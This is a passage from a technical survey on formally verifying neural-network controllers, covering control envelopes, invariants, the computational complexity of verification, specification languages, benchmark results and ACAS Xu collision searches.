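For a linear controller, the property can be checked by hand. Let $T = 0.5$, and let the controller steer towards the 2-metre mark with $f(p) = 2 - p$. Then

$$p + 0.5\,(2 - p) = 1 + 0.5p,$$

which is positive for every positive $p$, so the car is safe for unlimited time. A more aggressive version, $f(p) = 3(2 - p)$, gives $3 - 0.5p$, which is positive only below 6 metres. At 10 metres it chooses −24 metres per second, and half a second later the car is at −2.

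Even the aggressive controller is safe if the car starts below 6 metres. From any position between 0 and 6, the car moves towards a point between 0 and 3, so it never leaves the range from 0 to 6. The proof succeeds with this smaller range as the invariant. A counterexample to the network's property is therefore a reason to check the invariant as well as the network, because the system may never reach the counterexample state.

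The vancomycin device described earlier has a property of the same form: $x + c f(x) \le C$ whenever $0 \le x \le C$. Here $x$ is the current concentration, $C$ the safe limit and $c$ the peak concentration that one unit of the drug adds in a given patient. A violation is the strict inequality $x + c f(x) > C$, which the verifier Marabou cannot handle, so Sirman and colleagues instead required $x + c f(x) < C$. But at $x = C$ even a dose of zero breaks that rule. They therefore check the top 1 percent of the concentration range separately. There the dose must be below a tiny threshold, and they count any dose below it as zero.

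### ModelPlex, VerSAILLE and NCubeV

For realistic systems, three methods take over the work done by hand above. ModelPlex takes a proven control envelope and derives a formula that compares the state before and after the controller acts. For the one-dimensional car, with a plus sign marking new values, the formula is

$$p^+ = p \;\land\; p + Tv^+ > 0 \;\land\; t^+ = 0.$$

Under this formula, the controller may not move the car by itself, must choose a permitted velocity and must reset the clock. The system can evaluate the formula as it runs and replace any forbidden action with a safe one, such as $v = 0$. If the network ranks several actions, the system can instead take the highest-ranked permitted one.

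VerSAILLE uses the ModelPlex formula before deployment. Teuber and colleagues combine it with the invariant into one query for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. They proved that if a sound verifier finds no such state, the system keeps the envelope's safety guarantee when the network replaces the envelope. To define this replacement exactly, they represent the network as a hybrid program, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. The mirror is used only to prove that the method is correct, so nobody has to analyse it in KeYmaera X.

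The query for the one-dimensional car is linear, so most verifiers could check it. Once a car has to brake, the stopping distance adds squares of the speed to the query. The envelope also has alternatives. In the same paper's cruise control example, the car may brake fully at any time, hold its speed if one condition is met, and choose another acceleration if a different condition is met. The resulting query contains polynomials and many nested uses of "and" and "or".

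To handle such queries, NCubeV (written N³V in the 2024 paper) first encloses each polynomial between linear pieces so that an ordinary verifier can work with it. It then divides the input space into regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region into one query. In the paper's aircraft example, this produced about 19,000 queries, while expanding every combination could have produced up to 39 trillion.

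Finally, NCubeV must rule out false alarms, because a counterexample to the linear version may satisfy the original polynomial condition. In a region around any counterexample, the network reduces to a linear formula. NCubeV substitutes that formula into the polynomial condition and passes the result to an exact solver, which only has to search over the network's few inputs. Teuber and colleagues proved the procedure sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces, within given ranges of inputs and outputs.

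### The aircraft results of 2024

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 units. The control envelope and its invariant came from an earlier dL proof about the same kind of system, so the new work was checking the networks.

For an intruder in level flight, the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and the other six failed. Each proof took about 20 minutes, and the one for "do not climb" succeeded only because the exact solver removed false alarms. For each failed network, NCubeV listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples, which took roughly four to five and a half hours. In one counterexample, a network that had advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute switched to advising a descent,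 and the aircraft came dangerously close 6 seconds later, although a collision course was still avoidable when the advice changed.

The two proofs cover less than "safe forever" suggests. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the intruder climbs or descends. The networks were also small, with 270 units, though they were the largest the authors had verified. The paper reports that earlier work on unlimited time in similar settings used networks of no more than 30 units.

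The two halves of the argument used separate tools, KeYmaera X for the plant and NCubeV for the network, and Daggitt and colleagues point out that they were joined with pen and paper. Vehicle makes that connection inside a theorem prover. But Teuber and colleagues objected in 2024 that Vehicle could import only linear properties, which they considered too restrictive for realistic plants. This restriction doesn't affect the vancomycin device, because its property is linear in the dose.

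### Checking the step without an envelope

Zhou and Tripakis use invariants without a control envelope. The user proposes an invariant, and their algorithm checks whether one step of this particular network and plant preserves it. A general-purpose solver struggles with the network, and a network verifier cannot handle the plant, so the algorithm looks for an intermediate condition, the bridge, that separates the two tasks:

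$$Inv \land Network \Rightarrow Bridge, \qquad Bridge \land Plant \Rightarrow Inv'.$$

The controller $f(p) = 2 - p$ shows how this works. Suppose the car moves in steps of exactly half a second and the proposed invariant is $0 < p < 6$. Over this whole range, the velocity lies between −4 and 2. Knowing only these two ranges, the solver must allow for a car near 0 that moves at −4 and ends up near −2, although the controller would never choose −4 there. The algorithm therefore splits the range in half. Between 3 and 6, the velocity lies between −4 and −1, so the next position is between 1 and 5.5, which is inside the invariant. The lower half still fails, but one more split settles it:

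| Position now | Velocity | Bounds on the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 to 3 | −1 to 0.5 | 1 to 3.25 |
| 3 to 6 | −4 to −1 | 1 to 5.5 |

The first two columns of this table connect safety for unlimited time to a check on the network. They have to record which velocities go with which positions, because the range of velocities alone is not enough.

In the experiments, networks steered an object through a two-dimensional region, in some cases with random-looking disturbances that the proof had to cover. The algorithm decided each of the 18 cases in under 6 seconds, including those with networks of two layers of 1,024 units. A single solver given the whole problem took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56. The invariant held in 17 cases, and the network violated it in the other. That violation does not prove that the object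 ever leaves the safe region.

These networks are much larger than the aircraft ones, but the problem is easier because the plant's state changes in discrete steps by simple arithmetic and the invariant is a rectangle. A dL envelope covers continuous motion and needs only one proof for all networks, whereas Zhou and Tripakis have to check the plant again whenever the network changes.

### Who finds the invariant?

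All these methods need someone to propose an invariant, and for continuous motion that has usually been an expert. *CESAR* (2023) automates part of the work. For a train that can brake or accelerate, for example, it computes the states from which the train can be kept safe forever and the conditions under which each action is permitted.

Language models can now do some of the expert's work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X, which checked them and returned any errors. GPT-5 proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. One of them had taken a human expert three days. In another, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but can only add animals, at unpredictable times. The invariant keeps both populations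 at or below the level at which they balance each other, so the department can always top them up to that level, where they stay. None of the five systems contained a neural network, but VerSAILLE needs a proven envelope as its starting point, and proofs like these can provide one.

Another approach is to learn the invariant. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a second network as a certificate, for example a function that is positive on a set of safe states and stays positive after every step. Training uses only sampled states, so a solver then has to check the certificate's conditions on all states. That check has been the bottleneck, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) speeds it up by replacing the exact nonlinear conditions with stricter linear ones.

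### What the proof assumes about the plant

The safety guarantee holds only while the plant behaves as the equations describe. The one-dimensional car is assumed to change speed instantly, measure its position exactly and receive a new decision within $T$ seconds. At 10 metres, with $T = 0.5$, the envelope permits a velocity of −19 metres per second. If a computer stall delays the next decision to 0.6 seconds, the car will already be at −1.4 metres, even though the network satisfied its property. More realistic models use weaker assumptions, such as a minimum braking force, but they still need assumptions. In a highway study, Prebet and colleagues found that even the simulator used for training did not match its written description.

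Engineers can measure how often the assumptions hold. Ishii (2026) did this in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* for the steering and speed controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The controller is conventional software, but the same check would work for a network. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle model approaches its target points safely, then compared the model's conditions with recordings of simulated drives. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 84 percent of the recorded stretches met all the conditions in a simple simulator and 77 percent in a more detailed one. The vehicle reached its target in all of these stretches. The proof does not apply to the others. About 10 percent of all stretches began outside the model's initial conditions, and others violated a condition later.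 For example, the model allows accelerations of up to 1.5 metres per second squared, but the recordings contained values of up to 2.5.

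## What does each gain in expressiveness cost the verifier?

Every language described so far can state properties that no verifier can settle in reasonable time. The network in the cruise control benchmark has 100 rectified linear units, so a single run involves 100 two-way choices. Anything an engineer adds to a property either increases the number of choices or leaves a harder problem to solve once the choices are made.

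### Linear bounds on one network

Fixing all 100 choices leaves only linear inequalities, but there are $2^{100}$ combinations. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that a shortcut is unlikely because finding a violation is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all problems in NP, but nobody has found one.

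The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. One half translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can evaluate this clause as

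$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big),$$

where ReLU stands for a rectified linear unit. The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up the results for all $m$ clauses, and a verifier that can tell whether the sum reaches $m$ has solved the puzzle.

But inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and $a = 0.5$ satisfies both "$a$ or $a$ or $a$" and "not $a$ or not $a$ or not $a$". The translation therefore needs extra units that detect such values. Katz and colleagues' original detector let every value from 0 to 1 through, a mistake they corrected in a later version. Sälzer and Lange's own detector computes

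$$\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero only at 0 and 1.

The other half of the proof must show that a computer can check a proposed violation quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed an input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that, when violating inputs exist, at least one has few enough digits to process. Sälzer and Lange instead propose which case applies to each unit, then solve the remaining linear inequalities. If these inequalities have a solution, they have one with few enough digits.

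Verification is still NP-hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and for networks whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed it for networks with only four units per layer. Only a fixed limit on the number of rectified linear units makes the problem easy. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) concludes that verification gets no easier when the network computes with rounded numbers, and cites a 2021 result that suggests it gets harder.

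These complexity results describe the worst case, and verifiers settle many ACAS Xu queries in seconds. The results also concern finding a violation, which anyone can then confirm by running the network. But no general method is known for giving a short, easily checked proof that a network has no violations.

### "Or" and second copies

Suppose a query requires "$A_i$ or $B_i$" for every $i$ from 1 to $k$. A verifier that accepts only lists of inequalities needs a separate query for each of the $2^k$ combinations, which is more than a million for $k = 20$. A single long "or" needs only one query per alternative. For example, if the network must advise "strong right", a violation means that it gives one of the other four advisories, so the verifier needs four queries.

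A verifier that handles "or" internally can treat each one as another two-way choice, so adding ten to a problem with 100 choices gives 110. The problem remains NP-complete because, as Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a rectified linear unit is itself an "or" between two linear cases. A network with a complicated condition attached is therefore still a set of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

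The same argument applies to properties that compare two runs. To check that a smaller gap never leads to weaker braking, the verifier needs two copies of the network, which means 200 choices instead of 100. Wurm places monotonicity in the same class as ordinary input-output properties, but the worst-case number of combinations rises from $2^{100}$ to $2^{200}$. The `equal-to` declaration in VNN-LIB 2.0 reduces the work without changing the worst case.

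Wurm gives another two-copy property, non-interference, which requires that certain inputs have no effect on the output. An existing tool for comparing two networks can check it without being modified. But Wurm considers requiring exactly zero effect the wrong specification for a trained network, which will usually violate it by an amount too small to matter.

### Products and polynomials

Once a property includes a stopping distance, as in $d > v^2/10$, fixing the network's 100 choices leaves a system of polynomial inequalities instead of a linear problem. The verifier must then decide whether the system has a solution in real numbers. Problems equivalent to this one form a class called $\exists\mathbb{R}$, after the existential theory of the reals. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. Some algorithms always find the answer, but their running time grows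 exponentially or worse with the number of variables.

The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 allows products of variables, so a perfectly legal query may be one that almost no verifier can process.

Products can also arise inside the network. An engineer may want to know whether a controller stays safe if memory faults or analogue hardware alter its weights slightly. Each weight is then an unknown that multiplies another unknown. Wurm proved that this problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even for networks without rectified linear units, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time. It remains $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete when each weight can vary only within a very small range.

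Smooth units have a similar effect. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) lists network verification as $\exists\mathbb{R}$-hard for many common nonlinear units. The hyperbolic tangent introduces exponentials into the constraints, and Bournez and colleagues point out that whether any algorithm can always decide such constraints exactly depends on unproven hypotheses.

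Verification becomes easier if the verifier doesn't have to be exact near the boundary of the unsafe region. In the version that Bournez and colleagues analyse, it must report a violation if some output comes within a distance $\delta$ of the unsafe region, and must report none if all outputs stay more than $2\delta$ away. Between the two, it may give either answer. This makes the problem NP-complete again for the hyperbolic tangent and most other common units.

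### Mixed quantifiers

VNN-LIB cannot express the requirement "for every distance there is some speed at which the network advises no turn", which combines "for all" with "there exists". A distance violates this requirement if the network advises a turn at every speed. Running the network once cannot confirm a violation, because checking even one distance is a verification problem over all speeds.

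Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that, for formulas of linear inequalities, each switch between "there exists" and "for all" moves the problem up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with NP. Wurm applies this to backdoors. An attacker who tampers with the training data can teach a camera-based network to give a chosen output whenever a certain patch of pixels appears. The verifier must decide whether there is a patch that produces that output in every image containing it. For patches with finitely many possible pixel values, Wurm proved this problem complete for the second level. A polynomial number of ordinary verification queries therefore cannot answer it unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists do not expect. Trying every patch is feasible only for tiny patches with few possible pixel values. A patch of 3 by 3 black or white pixels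 has 512 versions, but with 256 shades of grey it has $2^{72}$, or almost 5 sextillion.

The engineer can often avoid the mixture by replacing "there is some speed" with a specific speed, such as 700 feet per second. An ordinary query can then check whether the network advises no turn at that speed for every distance. If it does, the original property holds too. If the query fails, another speed might still work.

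### Many control steps

The cruise control network makes 50 decisions in 5 seconds, so a verifier that unrolls the loop must handle 5,000 two-way choices as well as the plant. Bournez and colleagues studied the simplest kind of loop, a network whose output becomes its next input. Finding a violation within a given number of steps is NP-complete when running time is measured against that number. But a bound of one million steps is only seven digits long, and unrolling the loop that far requires a million copies of the network. When running time is measured against the length of the written bound, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains problems outside NP.

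Tools that compute reachable sets avoid the combinations by simplifying the set at each step, which loses precision. Suppose a state $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the controller changes it by $-x/2$ at every step. The true range halves each time, so after ten steps $x$ is within 0.001 of zero. A tool that stores only the range of $x$ and the range of the change must allow for $x = 1$ together with a change of $+0.5$, although the actual change at $x = 1$ is $-0.5$. Its computed range for $x$ grows by half at each step and reaches about ±58 after ten. Better tools keep track of how the change depends on $x$, but this dependence becomes more complicated with every step, so they eventually have to simplify it too.

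### Unlimited time

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Bournez and colleagues prove this with a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the network's four numbers store the machine's tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero on the tape and the digit 3 for a one. Running the network a fixed number of times performs one step of the machine. The machine halts if and only if the state ever enters a certain region, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

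A verifier, however, receives a box of initial states, and almost none of them encode a tape. A state that doesn't encode one might enter the region by accident. The network therefore uses its fourth number as a flag, which rises above zero as soon as the network reads a digit other than 1 or 3 and never returns to zero.

A search that runs long enough will find a violation if one exists, but no general method can always confirm that there is none. The invariants described earlier are consistent with this, because each proves the safety of one particular system and someone has to find that invariant first. The undecidability proof also relies on numbers with unlimited digits. With 32-bit numbers, the same network would have at most $2^{128}$ states, so the question would be decidable in principle but not in practice.

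This proof does not depend on complicated physics. If the plant's equations contain exponentials, the verifier also faces the difficulty that the hyperbolic tangent creates, even over a single step.

### Several simple properties instead of one

Engineers can get around some of these limits, usually by giving up precision, completeness or a direct connection to the deployed network. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer turn a complicated property into several robustness problems. Their example is DroNet, a network that predicts a steering angle $s$ and a probability of collision $p$ from a drone's camera image. The property requires $s$ to lie between −5 and 5 degrees whenever $p$ is at most 0.1.

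The method first negates the property. A violation has $p \le 0.1$ and either $s < -5$ or $s > 5$, so there are two problems to solve. For each problem, the method adds one rectified linear unit per inequality to the end of the network. On the side with negative angles, and ignoring the difference between "less than" and "at most", the new units compute

$$\text{ReLU}(p - 0.1) + \text{ReLU}(s + 5).$$

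The sum is zero exactly when both inequalities hold, which means the input violates the property. Comparing the sum with a constant zero therefore classifies each input as a violation or not, as in DNNV. An adversarial attack, a program that looks for small input changes that alter a network's classification, can then search for violations of the original property.

This method covered 16 of the 17 published benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues examined. The exception was a requirement on how a cruise control behaves over time. On 100 problems about steering a car, attacks found 82 violations and the verifiers of the time found 33. None of those verifiers could process DroNet, which has 475,000 units, but two of the attacks found violations of all ten DroNet properties. An attack that finds no violation doesn't prove that the property holds, though a verifier can use the same translation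 to look for a proof. Each "or" still multiplies the number of problems.

### Part of the property inside the network

Kaulen and colleagues describe several VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks in which the network contains part of its own specification. In LinearizeNN, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its output must stay close to a linear function of its input. The query could not compare inputs with outputs, so an added connection copies the inputs to the end of the network, and an added layer evaluates the linear function. In ml4acopf, a network predicts settings for a power grid. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, so extra layers calculate how badly each prediction violates the grid's physical laws, and the query only limits the result.

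The same technique can be used to include the plant. The benchmark LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a drone, replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The verifier then needs to handle only rectified linear units, but its proof is about the approximation. The proof doesn't apply to the drone until someone bounds the difference between the approximation and the real equations.

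Signal temporal logic can also go into the network, because its satisfaction margin uses only maximums and minimums, and a single rectified linear unit can calculate either:

$$\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \min(a,b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b).$$

Take the requirement that the gap exceed 10 metres at second 0 or at second 1, and write $g_0$ and $g_1$ for the two gaps. The margin is the larger of $g_0 - 10$ and $g_1 - 10$, so the extra layer computes

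$$g_1 - 10 + \text{ReLU}(g_0 - g_1).$$

For gaps of 12 and 9 metres this gives $-1 + 3 = 2$, and for 7 and 9 metres it gives $-1 + 0 = -1$. A verifier only has to check whether the output can be zero or less.

The savings grow with nesting. Suppose that at some second from 0 to 4 the gap must exceed 10 metres and stay above 10 for the next 2 seconds, with one sample per second. The property is violated when each of the five starting times has at least one bad sample among its three, which gives $3^5 = 243$ cases to list. Computing the margin takes only 14 rectified linear units, two for each of the five minimums and four for the maximum over them. Those units could in theory create more than 243 cases, but a verifier splits them only where its bounds are too loose. The method requires the whole unrolled loop as one network, and it does not cover the time between samples.

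### Grids, "unknown" and statistics

Rounding the state to a grid makes the number of states finite. If the system rounds every measurement before the network reads it, a program can run the network once for each grid point and store the results in a table. A search through the grid cells can then cover unlimited time. Bak and Tran analysed ACAS Xu this way. The table grows quickly, since five measurements with 100 values each give 10 billion grid points. The search may also find a path through the cells that no real flight could follow, and a proof applies only if the deployed system rounds its measurements too.

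Accepting "unknown" as an answer saves the most time. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, complete verifiers need exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones solve a simplified problem in polynomial time. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(2x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which is zero for every $x$, and the property requires an output below 0.5 for $x$ between −1 and 1. An incomplete verifier replaces each unit with straight lines that enclose it. In this range, $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ is at most $x + 1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at least $x/2$. The output is therefore at most

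$$(x + 1) - 2 \cdot \frac{x}{2} = 1,$$

which is too weak, so the answer is "unknown". Other lines give no better result. A complete verifier splits the range at zero. On each side both units are exactly linear, the bound becomes zero and the property is proved. This method, branch and bound, is the basis of most leading verifiers.

A statistical guarantee is weaker still. The verifier NNV can handle larger networks by sampling them, but its guarantees are then only probabilistic. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entrant, can report that a property holds after sampling inputs, without any proof. If one input in a million violates the property, 100,000 independent random samples will miss all such inputs about 90 percent of the time. A controller that acts ten times a second makes a million decisions in about 28 hours, so it would meet one such input in that time on average if its inputs followed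 the same distribution as the samples.

### Where the tools stand

Seven tools completed VNN-COMP 2025, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and SobolBox came last. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights, while the largest network in the regular benchmarks had 68 million and the largest in the extended ones had 138 million. These sizes make verifiers look more capable than they are, because the 68-million-weight network has only five inputs, and some properties of the 138-million-weight network allow only one pixel to change.

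Control loops remain much harder to verify. *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) applies branch and bound to the network and a nonlinear plant together. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's equations between linear bounds, just as other verifiers enclose the network's units. If the bound is too weak, CLIPPER can split a unit of the network or the range of a state at any step of the trajectory, and it picks the split that seems likely to improve the bound most. With the same number of splits, splitting states mid-trajectory gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

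The paper tests CLIPPER on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025 and counts 10 as solved, against 8 for CORA and 7 for immrax. Four of the 12 properties do not hold, and for those a tool only had to compute a reachable set to be credited with a solution. Of the eight that hold, CLIPPER proved six, CORA five and immrax three. The table gives the times in seconds for these eight, with a dash where a tool failed or does not support the problem.

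| System | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA, staying in a box | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Unicycle | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Navigation, first controller | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation, second controller | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
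| Quadrotor | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | – | – | – | – |

CORA is faster on the unicycle and the navigation robot, probably because these vehicles turn. CLIPPER stores each reachable set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, so after eight such turns the square is back where it started but the box is 16 times too wide. CLIPPER needs more splits to compensate.

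All these results are for a simplified plant that moves in discrete steps, so a proof or counterexample may not be valid for the continuous plant. Tools in ARCH-COMP proved the single pendulum property and two TORA properties about reaching a box. *Closing the Loop* lists all three as not holding, probably because the discretised systems move differently.

### Small languages or expressive ones

Because every added feature makes the verifier's work harder, one could limit a specification language to what verifiers can handle. Roy and colleagues kept VNN-LIB 2.0 free of quantifiers and function definitions, so its meaning can be defined exactly in a few pages and the definition checked by a computer. Every developer can implement such a language, and a second person can read a short query line by line. Whoever writes a query can also see directly how much it adds to the verifier's work, because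 a second copy of the network has to appear as a second declaration.

Cordeiro and colleagues argue for more expressive languages. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics but, for a small image, a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, and the author has to negate the property by hand. Nobody can properly review a file that long. Daggitt and colleagues add that ordinary software verification faced the same problem and solved it with languages such as Dafny, whose compilers produce the low-level queries. In their view, a language that exposes the limits of today's verifiers restricts its users unnecessarily.

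An expressive language can hide how much work a property creates for the verifier. A single extra "or" may double the number of queries. A property with one "for all" inside another may take seconds to verify, but changing either one to "there exists" may make the compiler reject it. The user must also trust the compiler. Daggitt and colleagues argue that each step of Vehicle's compilation preserves the meaning of the specification, but they leave a fully formal proof for future work.

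A small language such as VNN-LIB is adequate for ACAS Xu property 3, which takes nine lines, if the bounds are scaled correctly. A more expressive language is safer for images or for rules that involve several physical quantities, because a mistake is easier to find in one readable line than in a thousand generated ones. The expressive language must still compile to a small language with an exact meaning, or nobody could check the compiler.

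## Can a controller satisfy its stated properties and still be unsafe?

The ACAS Xu networks satisfy most of the ten standard properties, but an aircraft that follows their advice can collide with another. The properties cover a tiny fraction of possible encounters, and none of them refers to how the aircraft move.

### How much the properties cover

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) lists the input ranges in which the system should work. Dividing each input's range in property 3 by its full range gives the share of that range the property covers.

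| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0.00494 |
| $\theta$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.0191 |
| $\psi$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ | 3.10 to $\pi$ | 0.00662 |
| $v_{own}$ | 100 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 0.2 |
| $v_{int}$ | 0 to 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 | 0.2 |

The product of the five shares is about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so property 3 covers 2.5 inputs in every 100 million.

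The other properties add little. Properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply to the network for two aircraft at the same altitude with no earlier turn advisory, and together they cover about 0.07 percent of its inputs. Almost all of that coverage is from properties 1 and 6, which concern distant intruders. The three properties about nearby intruders (3, 4 and 5) together cover 3 inputs in 100 million, and property 4 contributes nothing to that figure because it fixes $\psi$ at exactly zero. Property 7 covers every input of one network, but it only forbids strong turns, and Reluplex timed out on it.

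These shares count all inputs equally, and a close head-on encounter surely matters more than its share suggests. But even there, property 3 does little for safety, because it checks that the network reacts sensibly at a point where any reaction comes too late. The aircraft pass each other within a second, in which even the strongest turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. The bounds on the angles limit the sideways distance between the two flight paths to about 150 feet. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, one will occur whatever the network advises.

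### Fixing the advisory everywhere

An engineer could keep adding properties until the properties determined the advisory for every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, come close to this with two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They treat the designers' whole lookup table as the specification. After training a network on the table, they run it on every grid point and store the points where it disagrees in a second, much smaller table. In operation, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, although the network alone gets about 97 percent right. For the turning system, the network and the small table together take up almost a thousand times less space than the original.

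Christensen and colleagues call these outputs "100% correct", meaning that they match the table. But matching the table does not guarantee that aircraft stay apart. In simulations with sensor noise by Julian and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu table led to a near mid-air collision in about one in 6,500 encounters. Their first large network, which copied the table imperfectly, led to one in about 7,900, so a perfect copy would have done slightly worse than that network.

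No list of input-output properties can guarantee that a controller is safe, because none of them describes the plant it controls. Suppose two aircraft carry the same networks, and one starts to turn immediately while the other takes five seconds to respond. Every proof about the networks holds for both aircraft, but the slower one may turn too late.

### Bak and Tran's search for collisions

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved the networks free of collisions from every initial state. Bak and Tran set out to do so in 2022. They assumed perfect sensors, advisories that take effect at once, ideal turns, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. Any collision under these conditions is therefore caused by the advisories or the encounter itself, not by noise or delay. They defined a collision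 as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation.

Rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid first made the number of possible network inputs finite. In the first attempt, the grid spacing was 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees.

The search then works backwards from the collision in steps of one second. For each advisory, it calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, rounds those states and runs the network on them. It keeps only the states in which the network would have given that advisory. If no states remain, this collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision. Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 pieces, and each needs its own search.

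To rule out paths that exist only in the rounded system, they replayed each one without rounding. If the replay was safe, they halved the grid spacing and tried again. They proved that this procedure eventually ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system.

The proof attempt failed within about a minute, and the collisions it found also occurred without rounding. Bak and Tran describe four in detail.

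| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder arrives from out of range | 140 | 1,113 | The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, and they still come within 309 feet |
| Intruder approaches from behind | 114 | 1,100 | The network turns the ownship into the intruder's path, and they come within 254 feet |
| Aircraft reach the same altitude after 75 seconds | 964 | 1,198 | The network keeps advising right turns, and they are 498.5 feet apart when vertical separation ends |
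| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | The network switches from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision |

The second encounter is the most troubling because the safety system caused the collision. If both aircraft had flown straight from the published starting position, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. After a few seconds, however, the network advised a weak right turn and maintained it for most of a minute, which brought the ownship back into the intruder's path.

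In the fourth encounter, the switch from left to right happens as the angle $\theta$ to the intruder passes from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Physically this is a tiny movement directly behind the ownship, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other, which probably causes the switch.

### Where the rounded system was safe

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and tried again. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed and heading. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The third encounter in the table shows that the guarantee does not extend to ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

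For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number in the original evaluation. They ran 100 batches for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 for aircraft that reach the same altitude later. The first group averaged 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. The second averaged 0.07, so a single batch would most likely have shown none.

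Simulation also missed the less obvious collisions. In the collisions it found at the same altitude, the ownship flew at an average of 133 feet per second and the intruder at 998. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but its figures are clear.) The fastest ownship to collide in 150 million of these simulations flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882. The slowest intruder in the simulated collisions flew at 928 feet per second, while the intruder in the fourth encounter above flew at 390.

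### Lower risk or no collisions

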